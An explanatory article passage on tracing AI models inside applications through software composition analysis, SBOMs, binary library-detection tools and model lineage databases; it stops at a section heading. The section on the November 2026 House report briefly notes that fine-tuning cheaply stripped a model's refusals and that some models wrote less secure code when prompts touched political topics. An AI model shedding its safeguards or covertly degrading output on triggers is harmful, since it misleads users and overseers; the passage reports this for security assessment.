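# Identifying the AI model inside an application to trace its known vulnerabilities

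## Composition analysis and the models inside applications

Software composition analysis identifies the third-party components in a program and their versions. Almost every program reuses other people's code, such as libraries that encrypt data or write log files. When a researcher finds a security flaw in a library, every program that includes the affected version may have the flaw too. People mostly use composition analysis to find which of the programs they run include that version, though companies also use it to check that they comply with open-source licences.

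The usual example is Log4j, a small Java logging library in which a critical flaw became public in December 2021. Organisations with an inventory of their dependencies knew within hours where they used the library, as Soto Valero (2026) recalls in *Your Model Is a Dependency*, while everyone else had to search through files.

Many applications now also contain an AI model or call one over the internet, and often the vendor did not train that model from scratch. If someone reports a serious flaw in one version of a model, a company that has bought two hundred applications has to find which of them contain that model or something made from it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites one such report, a February 2024 disclosure that roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models, carried malicious code that would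 run on any machine that loaded them. Few companies look ready for the search. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark of 26 systemically important banks, of which fewer than half had a centralised, tool-based inventory of their AI. An inventory also covers only the AI a bank knows it is using, and the bank may know little about the AI in software it has bought.

### How the work goes for ordinary software

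In *Are We There Yet?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues divide composition analysis into three steps. The tool first splits the program into packages, source files or single functions. It then compares each piece with a reference database of known open-source projects and their versions to decide which project, if any, the piece came from. Code that the vendor wrote should match nothing. Libraries copy code from one another, and these internal clones can make a match ambiguous. Finally, the tool searches a vulnerability database for each library and version it has identified.

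In their notation, the procedure is C = F(S, D), where S is the software, D is the databases, and C is a list that pairs each library with whatever the user wants to know about it, usually its known vulnerabilities. D limits the results, because a tool can recognise only the components listed in one database and warn only of the flaws recorded in the other.

Most of those records start in the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs with US government money. The programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the Log4j flaw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in new CVE records within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score and the affected product versions, as Poireault (2026) describes in *NIST Seeks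 Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. The version list allows a tool that finds Log4j 2.14 in a program to report that the program has the Log4j flaw.

NIST's analysts can't keep up with new CVEs. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised only entries that meet certain criteria. The rest still appear in the NVD, but NIST adds details to them only if resources allow. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research. The total exceeded that forecast, passing 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). So even when a tool correctly identifies an ordinary library, the library's vulnerability records may be incomplete.

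### Declared and detected components

A buyer can learn what is in a program by asking the vendor, who may provide a software bill of materials (SBOM). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners define an SBOM as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients" in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The inventory is nested because components have components of their own. The agencies published this guidance on 29 July 2026, according to the date on the announcement from the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency and a co-author. The guidance covers AI software, software used over the internet and installed programs, according to HSToday's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Strengthen Supply Chain Security*.

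SBOMs differ in where their information comes from. MITRE's *Leveraging SBOMs Throughout the Enterprise SDLC* (2026) sets out the six types that CISA's community work distinguishes. Developers can make a "source" SBOM from their own files, or a "build" SBOM while turning those files into a release. Both are declarations by the people who made the software. An "analyzed" SBOM comes from examining the finished product, and an outsider can make one. According to *SbomType*, part of the SPDX standard format for these lists, such analysis generally requires a variety of heuristics.

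Declared lists of components can be wrong even when vendors act in good faith. OpenSSF's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents* points out that a list made from source files may include components that never run or that the compiler left out of the deployed program, and may omit plugins and other parts that load only at run time. Vendors may also not know about components they inherited through the libraries they chose, and some prefer not to disclose what they use.

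Detection doesn't rely on the vendor, but it can use only the traces that remain in the software. Purchased software usually arrives as a binary, meaning compiled machine instructions without the source code. Compilers remove variable names and types, and optimisation rearranges the program's structure, so many techniques that work on source code fail. Wang and colleagues found that a tool can still often attribute a function to the right library. Identifying the exact version remained difficult even with advanced methods, which is a problem because vulnerabilities are recorded by version.

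### Precision and recall

A scanner can flag applications that don't contain the flawed model and miss applications that do, and researchers score these two errors separately. If 10 of the company's 200 applications contain the model and a scanner flags 8 applications, 6 of them correctly, then it has wrongly flagged 2 and missed 4.

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 6 / 8 = 75%.
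- **Recall** is the share of real cases that the scanner found: 6 / 10 = 60%.

The company makes two needless enquiries, and four affected applications stay in use unchecked. Wang and colleagues calculate the same ratios for the libraries inside a single program and combine them in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 67% for this scanner. Accuracy would be a poor guide because the scanner classified 194 of 200 applications correctly, or 97%, but one that never flagged anything would have reached 95%.

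### What a model consists of, and how people make one from another

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Its architecture defines how many layers of arithmetic it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training. Together, the architecture and weights determine what the model computes. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into units and gives each unit a number. Developers normally distribute the tokenizer with the weights because both must use the same numbering.

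Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, but the developer may or may not also release the code and training data. For this reason, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats "open" as a range.

Few companies can afford to train a foundation model, so most start from somebody else's. There are several ways to do it:

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of a base model on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes the weights.
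- An **adapter** is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model frozen. It works properly only with the exact base version it was trained on.
- **Quantization** stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. The numbers in the file change, while the model often keeps its name.
- **Merging** combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, with no further training. The result descends from all of them.
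- **Distillation** trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student can resemble the teacher in behaviour without containing any of its weights.

A developer can do these one after another, and rename the result at the end.

Cesarano and Monperrus separate "symbolic" artifacts, such as scripts and container images, from "trained" ones, such as models. People can work out what a script does by reading it, but nobody can infer a model's behaviour just by inspecting its weights. People also can't rebuild a model and compare the result with the original, as they can in principle with compiled code, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights. A hash (a short code that changes if any bit of a file changes) will confirm that two model files are identical, but it can't link a fine-tuned or quantized version to its base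 model because their hashes are unrelated.

Model version names are also less precise than library version numbers, which normally refer to one fixed release. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a label such as "Llama-3 70B" can cover a set of files with different numerical behaviour, because operators quantize and convert models before running them.

### Three access situations

How much an examiner can find out depends mostly on what they can get at.

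Identification is easiest when the model file ships with the application, inside an installer, a phone app or a container image. The examiner can then open the file, read its labels, look at the tokenizer and compare the weights with those of known models. Researchers call this white-box access, and it is the case most like analysing a binary.

Often, though, the model runs on a server and the application sends it requests. If the examiner can also send requests to that endpoint (the address where the server accepts them), they have black-box access, meaning they see only inputs and outputs but control the inputs exactly. However, the operator can replace the model without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of GPT-4, whose accuracy on a test of recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Users had no version selector to switch back to the earlier model.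 An identification made through an endpoint may therefore not hold for long after the date of the test.

Identifying the model is hardest when the examiner has only the finished application, such as a support assistant or a button that summarises documents. The vendor's instructions, retrieved documents and output filters all sit between the examiner and the model, and the application may send different requests to different models. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that filters alone can make a system behave quite differently from the model inside it. Most customers of an online service probably have only this level of access. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask for access to the model's endpoint or file as a condition of the contract.

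### The House chairmen's report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Republican Representatives John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino of New York, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, as announced in the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Companies large and small are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, according to Smalley's account of the report in The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

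Most of the evidence comes from documents and briefings that three companies gave the committees. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main details. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere built the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, a fact that became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

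The chairmen conclude that use of these models is widespread but hard to track. A company can download the weights without dealing commercially with the developer, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a developer, so spending figures are little help in tracking use. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) add that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", and that tracing the derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

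It is unclear how widespread this is. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen say Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, and they describe the three companies they name as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Downloads are a weak proxy for use, since one download can serve millions of customers or none. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes adoption of open models as inherently hard to measure.

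The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also report that it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. If that is right, knowing which base model an application uses is not enough to tell whether that model's safeguards are still in place. The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

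In August, after the committees had written to DoorDash, Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Regardless of who is right, a buyer looking for a flawed model needs the same methods whether the model came from Hangzhou or California.

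The chairmen make twelve recommendations in the report, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure. They also propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers identify the models behind a product. The bill of materials would list only declared models, so a buyer who wanted to check it would still need a way to detect the model.

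## How composition analysis finds library versions in compiled code

Tools that detect components without the vendor's help already exist for libraries written in C and C++, two languages that developers compile before release.

### What survives compilation

In an example from *BinaryAI* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2024), a function named `DefaultLogDir` reads a setting into a variable named `env`, and tries a second setting if the first is empty. Compilation removes these names, so a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into something resembling C, can only label the function `FUN_00153d7b`, after its address, and the variable `pcVar1`. The two tests also become a single condition. But the logic is still recognisable, and the setting name "GOOGLE_LOG_DIR" remains because the program needs it to run.

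Many functions change more than this. An optimising compiler may copy a short function into every place that calls it (inlining), so that the function no longer exists separately. It may also reorder instructions. The same source code produces different instructions for an Intel laptop and an ARM phone, and at each optimisation level. Developers often strip the finished file too, deleting internal function names and debugging information.

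Some features usually remain:

- Text strings, such as error messages, sit in a read-only part of the file.
- A shared library keeps the names of the functions it exports to other programs or imports from them, because the operating system uses those names to connect the two.
- Numeric constants often come through unchanged.
- The call graph, a map of which functions call which others, stays mostly intact, although inlining removes some of its entries.

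Strings and exported or imported names can be enough to identify a library's version when the library ships as a separate file. *Too Quiet in the Library*, by Almanee, Ünal and colleagues, describes LibRARIAN, a tool that uses only these features. It correctly identified 91.15% of 904 known versions of 46 libraries. LibRARIAN leaves out control-flow features because they vary too much between compilations.

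Many libraries share such simple features, and some have hardly any. Jiang and colleagues found the string "407 Proxy Authentication Required", a standard web error, in more than 50 libraries. Almanee and colleagues found libraries that export a single function and hide everything else. Several newer tools therefore compare the functions themselves.

### Matching one function at a time

BinaryAI needs a reference database of source functions to match against. Jiang and colleagues collected 12,013 open-source C and C++ projects from GitHub and Linux source packages and extracted 56,342,179 distinct functions from all their tagged versions. The database also records which files and libraries contain each function. The team used source code because compiling thousands of projects automatically is difficult. ModX, a rival tool that compares binaries with binaries, had only 100 libraries in its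 database.

When someone submits a program, BinaryAI first decompiles it with Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering tool from the NSA. A language model then converts each decompiled function into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the function. BinaryAI has already computed embeddings for every source function in the database, so it can look up the source functions with the closest embeddings.

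This works only if a compiled function and its own source code land near each other. Jiang and colleagues started from Pythia, a small open language model with 410 million parameters, and trained it further on about 10 million matched pairs. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs. For the compiled function with embedding bᵢ, whose true source has embedding sᵢ, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

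−log [ exp(sim(bᵢ, sᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(bᵢ, sⱼ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. τ is a scale that the model learns, and the sum runs over all N source functions in the batch. The loss falls when the true pair becomes more similar than the N − 1 wrong pairs. Training also applies the formula from source to binary and averages the two losses. For `DefaultLogDir`, the trained model gives the compiled function and its source a similarity of 0.982.

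Similarity alone was a poor guide to the exact function. Jiang and colleagues identified the source of 23,529 compiled functions by hand. The model ranked the right function first for only 22.73% of them, in the first 10 candidates for 57.35%, and in the first 100 for 70.45%. The main difficulty is that library functions change slightly between versions, so the database contains many near-copies. Two older methods that rely on strings and constants did far worse, ranking the right function first less than 5% of the time.

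BinaryAI uses each function's position in the program to choose among the candidates. A compiler normally turns each source file into one object file, and a linker then joins the object files end to end, so functions from the same source file end up next to each other. If a function is in the middle of eleven others that all have a candidate in the same source file, it probably came from that file too, even if its highest-ranked candidate is in a different one.

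BinaryAI applies this idea to every source file that appears among the candidates. It finds the longest run of neighbouring compiled functions that could have come from the file, without using more source functions than the file contains. It then selects runs that don't overlap, preferring those that cover more of the program. Within each selected file, it checks the call graph. If one compiled function calls another, and the first one's candidate also calls the second one's, BinaryAI keeps both matches and discards the alternatives.

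With 100 candidates per function, this raised the share of correct first choices from 22.73% to 66.90%. The ceiling was 70.45%, since no amount of reordering can help when the right function isn't on the list, so the neighbours settled about 95% of the cases that they could have settled. The step also helped a different embedding model, CodeCMR, which went from 11.92% to 28.61% with 10 candidates. I.e. most of the remaining errors come from the embedding search, and a better search should improve the whole system. (A model's layers also have a fixed order, which could help in a similar way when someone compares weights.)

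These numbers come from only 15 programs, because labelling functions by hand takes so long. With 10 candidates, BinaryAI recovered the exact source of 71% of the labelled functions in one program and 27% in another. Function matching also remains difficult for newer tools. In *SBridge*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that no existing approach they tested ranked the right function first more than 43.31% of the time. SBridge instead compares blocks of control logic in the source and the binary, which helps with inlining, according to *Recall-Oriented Precise Binary-to-Source Function Matching* (2026).

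### From matched functions to libraries

Once it has matched the functions, BinaryAI gives each library a score:

score = functions of the library matched in the program / all functions in the library

It reports the library if the score is above 0.01, so a library with 3,000 functions needs at least 31 matches. The low threshold allows for the many programs that use only a small part of a library. Jiang and colleagues chose the value that gave the best F1 score.

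BinaryAI's developers tested it on 150 binaries from 85 popular projects, in which they had labelled 1,045 components by hand. BinaryAI found 679 of them and reported another 112 that weren't there, for a precision of 85.84% and a recall of 64.98%. The better of two commercial products had a precision of 73.36% and a recall of 59.81% on the same test.

Partial reuse caused 312 of the 366 misses. One program, for example, used eight functions from the database library LevelDB, too few to pass even a 1% threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of these cases but also produce more chance matches. *BinCoFer* (2025), which compares binaries with binaries, reports almost the same recall, 64.9%, with 89.3% precision on a smaller test of 40 binaries.

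When one file contains several libraries, the denominator of the similarity score can determine whether a library is detected. LibRARIAN divides the number of features that two binaries share by the number that appear in either, and requires a score above 0.85. Suppose a program contains all 1,000 features of a library along with 4,000 features from other code. The score is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2, so LibRARIAN's comparison rejects the library even though all of it is present. Dividing by the library's own 1,000 features instead gives a score of 1.

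Xu, Wang and colleagues use this second denominator in DeeperBin, a 2025 tool described in *Demystifying Cross-Language C/C++ Binaries*. They had studied Python and Java projects that include compiled C or C++ code, and found that about 81% of the C and C++ libraries in them were in "fused" binaries, which hold about five libraries each on average. One file in a racing game's Python package held 11. On 418 binaries from such projects, DeeperBin reached 81.2% precision and 84.6% recall. BinaryAI reached 67.1% precision, well below the figure from its developers' own test, and 61.4% recall. LibRARIAN's recall was 11.5%.

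Part of DeeperBin's advantage comes from ignoring code that doesn't help tell libraries apart. Standard tools generate the connecting code that lets Python or Java call C, so it looks much the same in unrelated libraries. When Xu and colleagues put this code back into the comparison, precision fell from 81.2% to 69.2%. DeeperBin also has a much larger database than most of its rivals, drawn from 832,939 binaries in three Linux distributions. It still missed 131 libraries, all absent from the database because the projects' own developers had written them and never published them in a Linux distribution.

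### Internal clones

Suppose a program contains zlib, a small compression library, and no other outside code. LLVM, a large toolkit for building compilers, includes its own copy of zlib. The database therefore lists the function `deflateInit` under both libraries, in zlib's `deflate.c` and in LLVM's `runtime/zlib/deflate.c`. A match to this function counts towards both, so a scanner could report LLVM and its vulnerabilities in a program that doesn't contain LLVM.

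BinaryAI handles these internal clones by attributing each function to the library where it first appeared. It relies on an earlier tool, TPLite, which compares the earliest release dates of each function across the libraries in the database in advance. If `deflateInit` appeared in zlib before LLVM, LLVM probably copied it. The directory name `zlib` inside LLVM is further evidence. TPLite uses this evidence to map which libraries reuse which others. When a matched function belongs to both zlib and LLVM, BinaryAI uses the map to drop LLVM and keep zlib.

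Jiang and colleagues examined all 112 of BinaryAI's false reports and traced every one to a gap in the map the filter relies on. The filter also needs the original library to be in the database with the right date. If zlib were missing, a filter based on dates would presumably credit the function to whichever library had copied it earliest.

DeeperBin guesses which package a library file originally came from by checking how much of each package's binary code the file makes up. A high proportion suggests that the package is the original. For example, the compiled zlib file makes up all of the binary code in the zlib package, but only a quarter of it in maqview, which includes a copy. This rule fails when a developer builds the copied library into a larger file, because the copy is no longer a separate file. Xu and colleagues found that these copies, called internal clones, still accounted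 for 115 of DeeperBin's 167 false reports. In the other 52, the tool had reported several branches of one library, which share most of their code. Fine-tunes of one base model are likely to cause similar confusion, since each contains a slightly altered copy of the same weights.

### Working out the version

Many programs contain old versions of libraries, with known flaws that newer versions have fixed. Almanee and colleagues found that library developers took about 55 days to release a security patch, while developers of popular Android apps took an average of 529 days to apply it.

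The easiest evidence is a version string, text such as "libFoo-1.0.2" that the library's developers put in the code. *LibvDiff* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,405 versions of 79 libraries and found version strings in only 42.5%. The strings can also mislead. Version 1.4.15 of the image library libpng contains the version string of zlib 1.2.11, because libpng includes zlib, and OpenVPN 2.3.4 contains both its own version and the text "OpenVPN 2.1".

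Without a usable string, a tool has to find differences in the code, and these can be tiny. Versions 2.5.4 and 2.5.5 of the font library FreeType have no version string, use the same function names, and differ in only two functions. In 2.5.4, one of these functions, `FT_Get_Glyph_Name`, rejects a character number greater than the number of characters in the font. In 2.5.5, it also rejects a character number equal to that count, and it returns a different error code.

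Dong and colleagues built LibvDiff around such differences. It works on a library that has already been identified. It compares the source code of each version with the next, records which functions and strings the developers added, removed or changed, and then checks which of those differences remain after compilation.

Comparing an unknown file with every version in detail would be slow, so LibvDiff first rules out unlikely versions. It takes the oldest and newest versions in its database and lists the exported functions that developers added or removed between the two. For each version, it counts how many of the added names and how many of the removed names are present. Versions released close together usually have similar counts. LibvDiff calculates the same two counts for the unknown file and keeps the versions whose counts are both within 20% of the file's. FreeType 2.5.4 and 2.5.5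 have identical counts, so both remain candidates.

The next step is to find the changed functions in the unknown file, where most internal names are gone. Exported functions keep their names, so LibvDiff starts from those. If exported function A directly calls a changed function in a known version, LibvDiff checks the functions that A calls in the unknown file. It follows longer routes through the call graph in the same way. This narrows the candidates from thousands of functions to a handful.

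Finally, LibvDiff compares the remaining versions two at a time and calculates a gap for each. For every changed function, it adds 1 minus the similarity between the unknown file's copy and that version's copy. If it finds a function in the unknown file that exists in only one of the versions, it adds 1 to the gap of the other. In Dong and colleagues' example, one version has a gap of 1 + (1 − 0.96) = 1.04 and the other has a gap of 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, so LibvDiff selects the second. It then compares the selected version with the next candidate.

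Dong and colleagues tested LibvDiff on 168 versions of nine libraries, compiled for four types of processor at four optimisation levels. When both processor and optimisation level differed from those in the database, LibvDiff identified the right version 95% of the time for libraries with version strings and 79% for those without. The best other tool got 51% without strings, and BinaryAI dropped from 85% to 21%. Some of LibvDiff's errors are harmless, because versions that differ only in documentation, tests or code for another platform can compile to the same program, which has the same vulnerabilities.

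However, every test file contained one complete library. On the fused binaries that Xu and colleagues collected, LibvDiff was right in 21 of 41 cases. Forty-one cases are too few to measure its accuracy well, but the result suggests that complete, separate libraries are an easier problem.

DeeperBin does better on fused binaries, identifying the correct version in 464 of 660 cases (70.3%). LibRARIAN identified the correct version for 57.7% of the libraries it found, and BinaryAI for 53.9% of those it found. DeeperBin first looks for a version string. Many Debian Linux packages include a configuration file that describes how the library's developers write version numbers, and Xu and colleagues used these files to generate search patterns for 31,855 of the 74,647 library versions in the database.

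If no pattern matches, DeeperBin looks for function and variable names that are rare elsewhere. It scores each name f in a version by

distinctiveness = (1 / n) × log₂(S / n)

where n is the number of library versions in the whole database that contain the name and S is the number of names in this version. In a version with 1,024 names, a name found nowhere else scores log₂(1,024) = 10. One that appears in 64 versions scores (1/64) × log₂(16), or about 0.06. DeeperBin ranks the names by this score and keeps a small set of the most distinctive ones to represent the version.

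Nearly all of DeeperBin's success at identifying versions comes from the strings. Its precision fell from 70.3% to 59.5% without the distinctive names, and to 10.8% without the search patterns. So the best published result on this kind of binary depends mainly on labels that library developers happened to leave in the code, which anyone can remove. The equivalent for a model would be the name in its configuration file, which is as easy to change.

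### Components that mix versions

All of these tools try to give each component one version number. But developers often copy a library's source files into their own project and later update only some of them, which leaves the component without a single version. For example, they may backport a security fix, which means copying it from a newer release without taking the rest of that release.

In *TIVER*, Choi and Woo examined 2,025 popular C and C++ projects on GitHub and assigned a version to each copied function separately. Of the 1,918 open-source components they analysed, 67% mixed code from more than one version, and the average was 3.49 versions per component. In 12% of cases, a project contained the same library in two or more places.

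One of their examples is ReactOS, a free operating system that can run Windows programs. In March 2024 it contained 68 source files from libxml2, a library for reading XML documents, and these came from six versions:

| libxml2 version | Files in ReactOS |
|---|---|
| 2.9.10 | 4 |
| 2.9.12 | 7 |
| 2.10.0 | 48 |
| 2.10.1 | 1 |
| 2.10.2 | 2 |
| 2.10.3 | 6 |

A tool that uses the majority version labels the whole component 2.10.0. Two published vulnerabilities, CVE-2022-40303 and CVE-2022-40304, affect that version, so a scanner reports that ReactOS has both. ReactOS has neither, because its developers had already updated the vulnerable files to 2.10.3, which contains the fixes. The label can also hide real vulnerabilities. If the 11 files from 2.9.10 and 2.9.12 contained a flaw that libxml2's developers fixed in 2.10.0, the scanner would not report it.

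Choi and Woo found that version 12.2.0 of the operating system FreeBSD includes a copy of the remote-login software OpenSSH that mixes code from more than ten versions. Most of the code comes from version 7.9. A scanner that treats all of it as 7.9 wrongly reports CVE-2018-20685, because FreeBSD had already taken the affected function from a later, fixed version. The scanner also misses CVE-2018-15919, because FreeBSD still used an older version of the function with that flaw.

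The TIVER paper compares a single-version scan of the 1,918 components with TIVER's function-by-function results. The scan reported 2,267 vulnerable functions. According to TIVER, 1,359 of these weren't in the program at all, because the developers had copied other parts of the library, and another 488 were there in a fixed version. The remaining 420 reports were correct, but the scan missed 507 vulnerable functions. Its precision was about 19% and its recall about 45%.

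These figures depend on TIVER's own output being correct, and Choi and Woo checked only about a tenth of the supposed false alarms by hand. They also used old versions of the projects, which probably raised the number of vulnerabilities. But the gap is large enough that I expect the conclusion to hold under a more careful check. Most of the false alarms come from assuming that a program contains the whole library, and mixed versions are the second most common cause.

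The same problem probably affects binary scans. Dong and colleagues ran LibvDiff on 351 firmware images, the built-in software of devices such as routers, and counted 27,440 vulnerabilities by checking whether each library's version fell in an affected range. If some manufacturers had backported fixes, that count is too high.

TIVER can't help a buyer who has only a binary. It needs the source code's file names and directories to separate one copy of a library from another and to discard common algorithms that merely resemble the library. Identifying components was hard even with the source. Choi and Woo used an existing tool, Centris, and had to discard 38.3% of its results as wrong. Merged AI models may be the closest parallel, since no single name describes them either.

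### How the tools compare on a large benchmark

Developers measured most of these accuracy figures on their own tools, using test sets of a few hundred or a few thousand binaries that they assembled themselves. BinaryAI's precision fell by almost 19 points when another group tested it on a different kind of program, so it is hard to know how far to trust any one of these figures.

*Understanding the Limitations of C/C++ Binary Third-Party Library Detection Tool* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. It tested 11 tools, including widely used commercial products and all the open-source research prototypes, on 38,228 cases involving 1,873 libraries. Average recall was below 60% and average precision was around 75%. Both figures are close to those of the imaginary scanner in the earlier example, and they cover only the detection of libraries, not any further errors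 in identifying the version.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to two causes. Compilation removes most of the source code's features, which leaves the tools little to match. The features that remain often belong to many libraries, partly because libraries include one another and partly because different libraries do similar jobs. A first-appearance filter can help when one library has copied another, as LLVM copied zlib, but not when two teams have independently written similar code for the same task, because neither version is the original.

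## Building a reference database of models, versions and descent

BinaryAI relied on a large collection of known projects and a map of which libraries reuse which. A scanner for AI models needs a similar collection and map. Hugging Face is the natural place to start. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models there. Uploaders added 1,145,805 of these in 2025, compared with 100,576 in 2022.

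### What each record holds

Hugging Face's API returns a model's publisher, repository name, creation date and the identifier of its latest commit (a saved state of the repository). It also returns whatever the uploader declared about the base model, licence and training data. The database's builders can download the files and add their hashes, the architecture settings and the tokenizer. To recognise altered copies, they also need to record features of the weights and the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts.

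Here are three entries for a fictitious model, Heron-7B. The second is another publisher's quantized copy, and the third is a fine-tune whose maker left the base-model field blank.

| Field | Base model | Quantized copy | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | northlab | quickquant | clinicsoft |
| Repository | northlab/heron-7b | quickquant/heron-7b-4bit | clinicsoft/triage-chat |
| Commit | 4f1c9a… | b07e22… | 91d3f8… |
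| Hash of weight file | a3e5… | 7c10… | e98b… |
| Architecture | 32 layers, width 4,096 | 32 layers, width 4,096 | 32 layers, width 4,096 |
| Precision | 16-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Hash of tokenizer | 5d2f… | 5d2f… | 5d2f… |
| Declared base model | none | northlab/heron-7b | blank |
| Inferred base model | none | northlab/heron-7b | northlab/heron-7b |
| Release date | 10 Feb 2026 | 12 Feb 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
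| Weight features | 224 numbers | almost the same as the base | close to the base |
| Answers to test prompts | 600 answers | almost the same as the base | similar to the base |

If an application ships the fine-tune unchanged, the matching hash identifies it. If the vendor has converted the file to another format, the hash is different and the scanner has to use the other fields. The architecture and tokenizer can rule out most candidates, but they can't identify the model on their own. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, point out that DINO, MAE and CLIP, three unrelated image models, all use the same architecture.

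Declared and inferred base models have separate rows because an uploader can omit or misstate a model's parent, while inference can wrongly identify a close relative as the parent.

The weight features need to be small so that each comparison doesn't require loading billions of weights. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reduces each weight matrix to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. It uses seven kinds of matrix per layer, so a 32-layer model has 224 numbers. If two models share a base, their numbers rise and fall together from layer to layer. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, this was enough to separate pairs with a shared base from pairs that only belonged to the same product series.

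### Repository names, commits and package URLs

A name like `northlab/heron-7b` refers to a repository whose contents can change, since the publisher can upload corrected weights under the same name. A commit identifies the exact files, so it is the closest equivalent to a library's version number. But editing the model's description also creates a new commit, so a database should group commits that share the same weight files.

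A package URL puts these parts into one standard string that other tools can read:

`pkg:huggingface/northlab/heron-7b@4f1c9a…`

The part after the @ is the commit, and without it the string identifies only the repository. Erfan and colleagues generated machine-readable records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and every record had a version and a package URL. So it is easy to get a precise identifier for models on Hugging Face.

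The names people actually use are much less informative. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that very few language models had a version in their name. Of those that did, 67% gave only a major version, such as "v2", which doesn't distinguish a small correction from the release before it. Publishers also often put each version in a separate repository, which leaves no single history on Hugging Face from version 1 to version 2. The database's builders then have to connect the two themselves.

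*I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of naming conventions, reports that names usually contain something about the model's architecture and task. It presents a tool that predicts both from the architecture alone, to flag names that don't fit. The tool was right 99.0% of the time about the broad model type (e.g. BERT or GPT-2), but only 72.0% about the specific architecture and 76.3% about the task. It can catch a GPT-2 model with "BERT" in its name, but not a fine-tune named after another fine-tune.

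### Snapshots and aliases of hosted models

Companies that host models identify them either by a snapshot name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, which is meant to stay fixed, or by an alias, such as `gpt-4o`, which the provider can point to a newer model at any time. An application that uses an alias can therefore change behaviour without any change to its code. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software that uses language models, advises developers to specify the snapshot and record it with each run.

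Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented names that a customer could pin to a fixed snapshot. Only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat`, the clearest example of a moving alias, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. An undated report of a flaw in `deepseek-chat` could refer to any of the ten.

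A database therefore needs to store an alias as a list of periods, each with a start date, an end date and a snapshot. It can't identify aliases by the format of their names, because Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation.

The same model can also differ between hosting companies. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at a stated 4-bit precision, while Groq serves it without disclosing the precision. Six of the seven hosting services they checked disclosed nothing about quantization. Microsoft's Azure also adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Retirement dates differ too. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. An application may therefore still be using a model through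 one provider after another has retired it.

Chatbot versions are harder to identify because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a developer service disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

### How many models declare a parent

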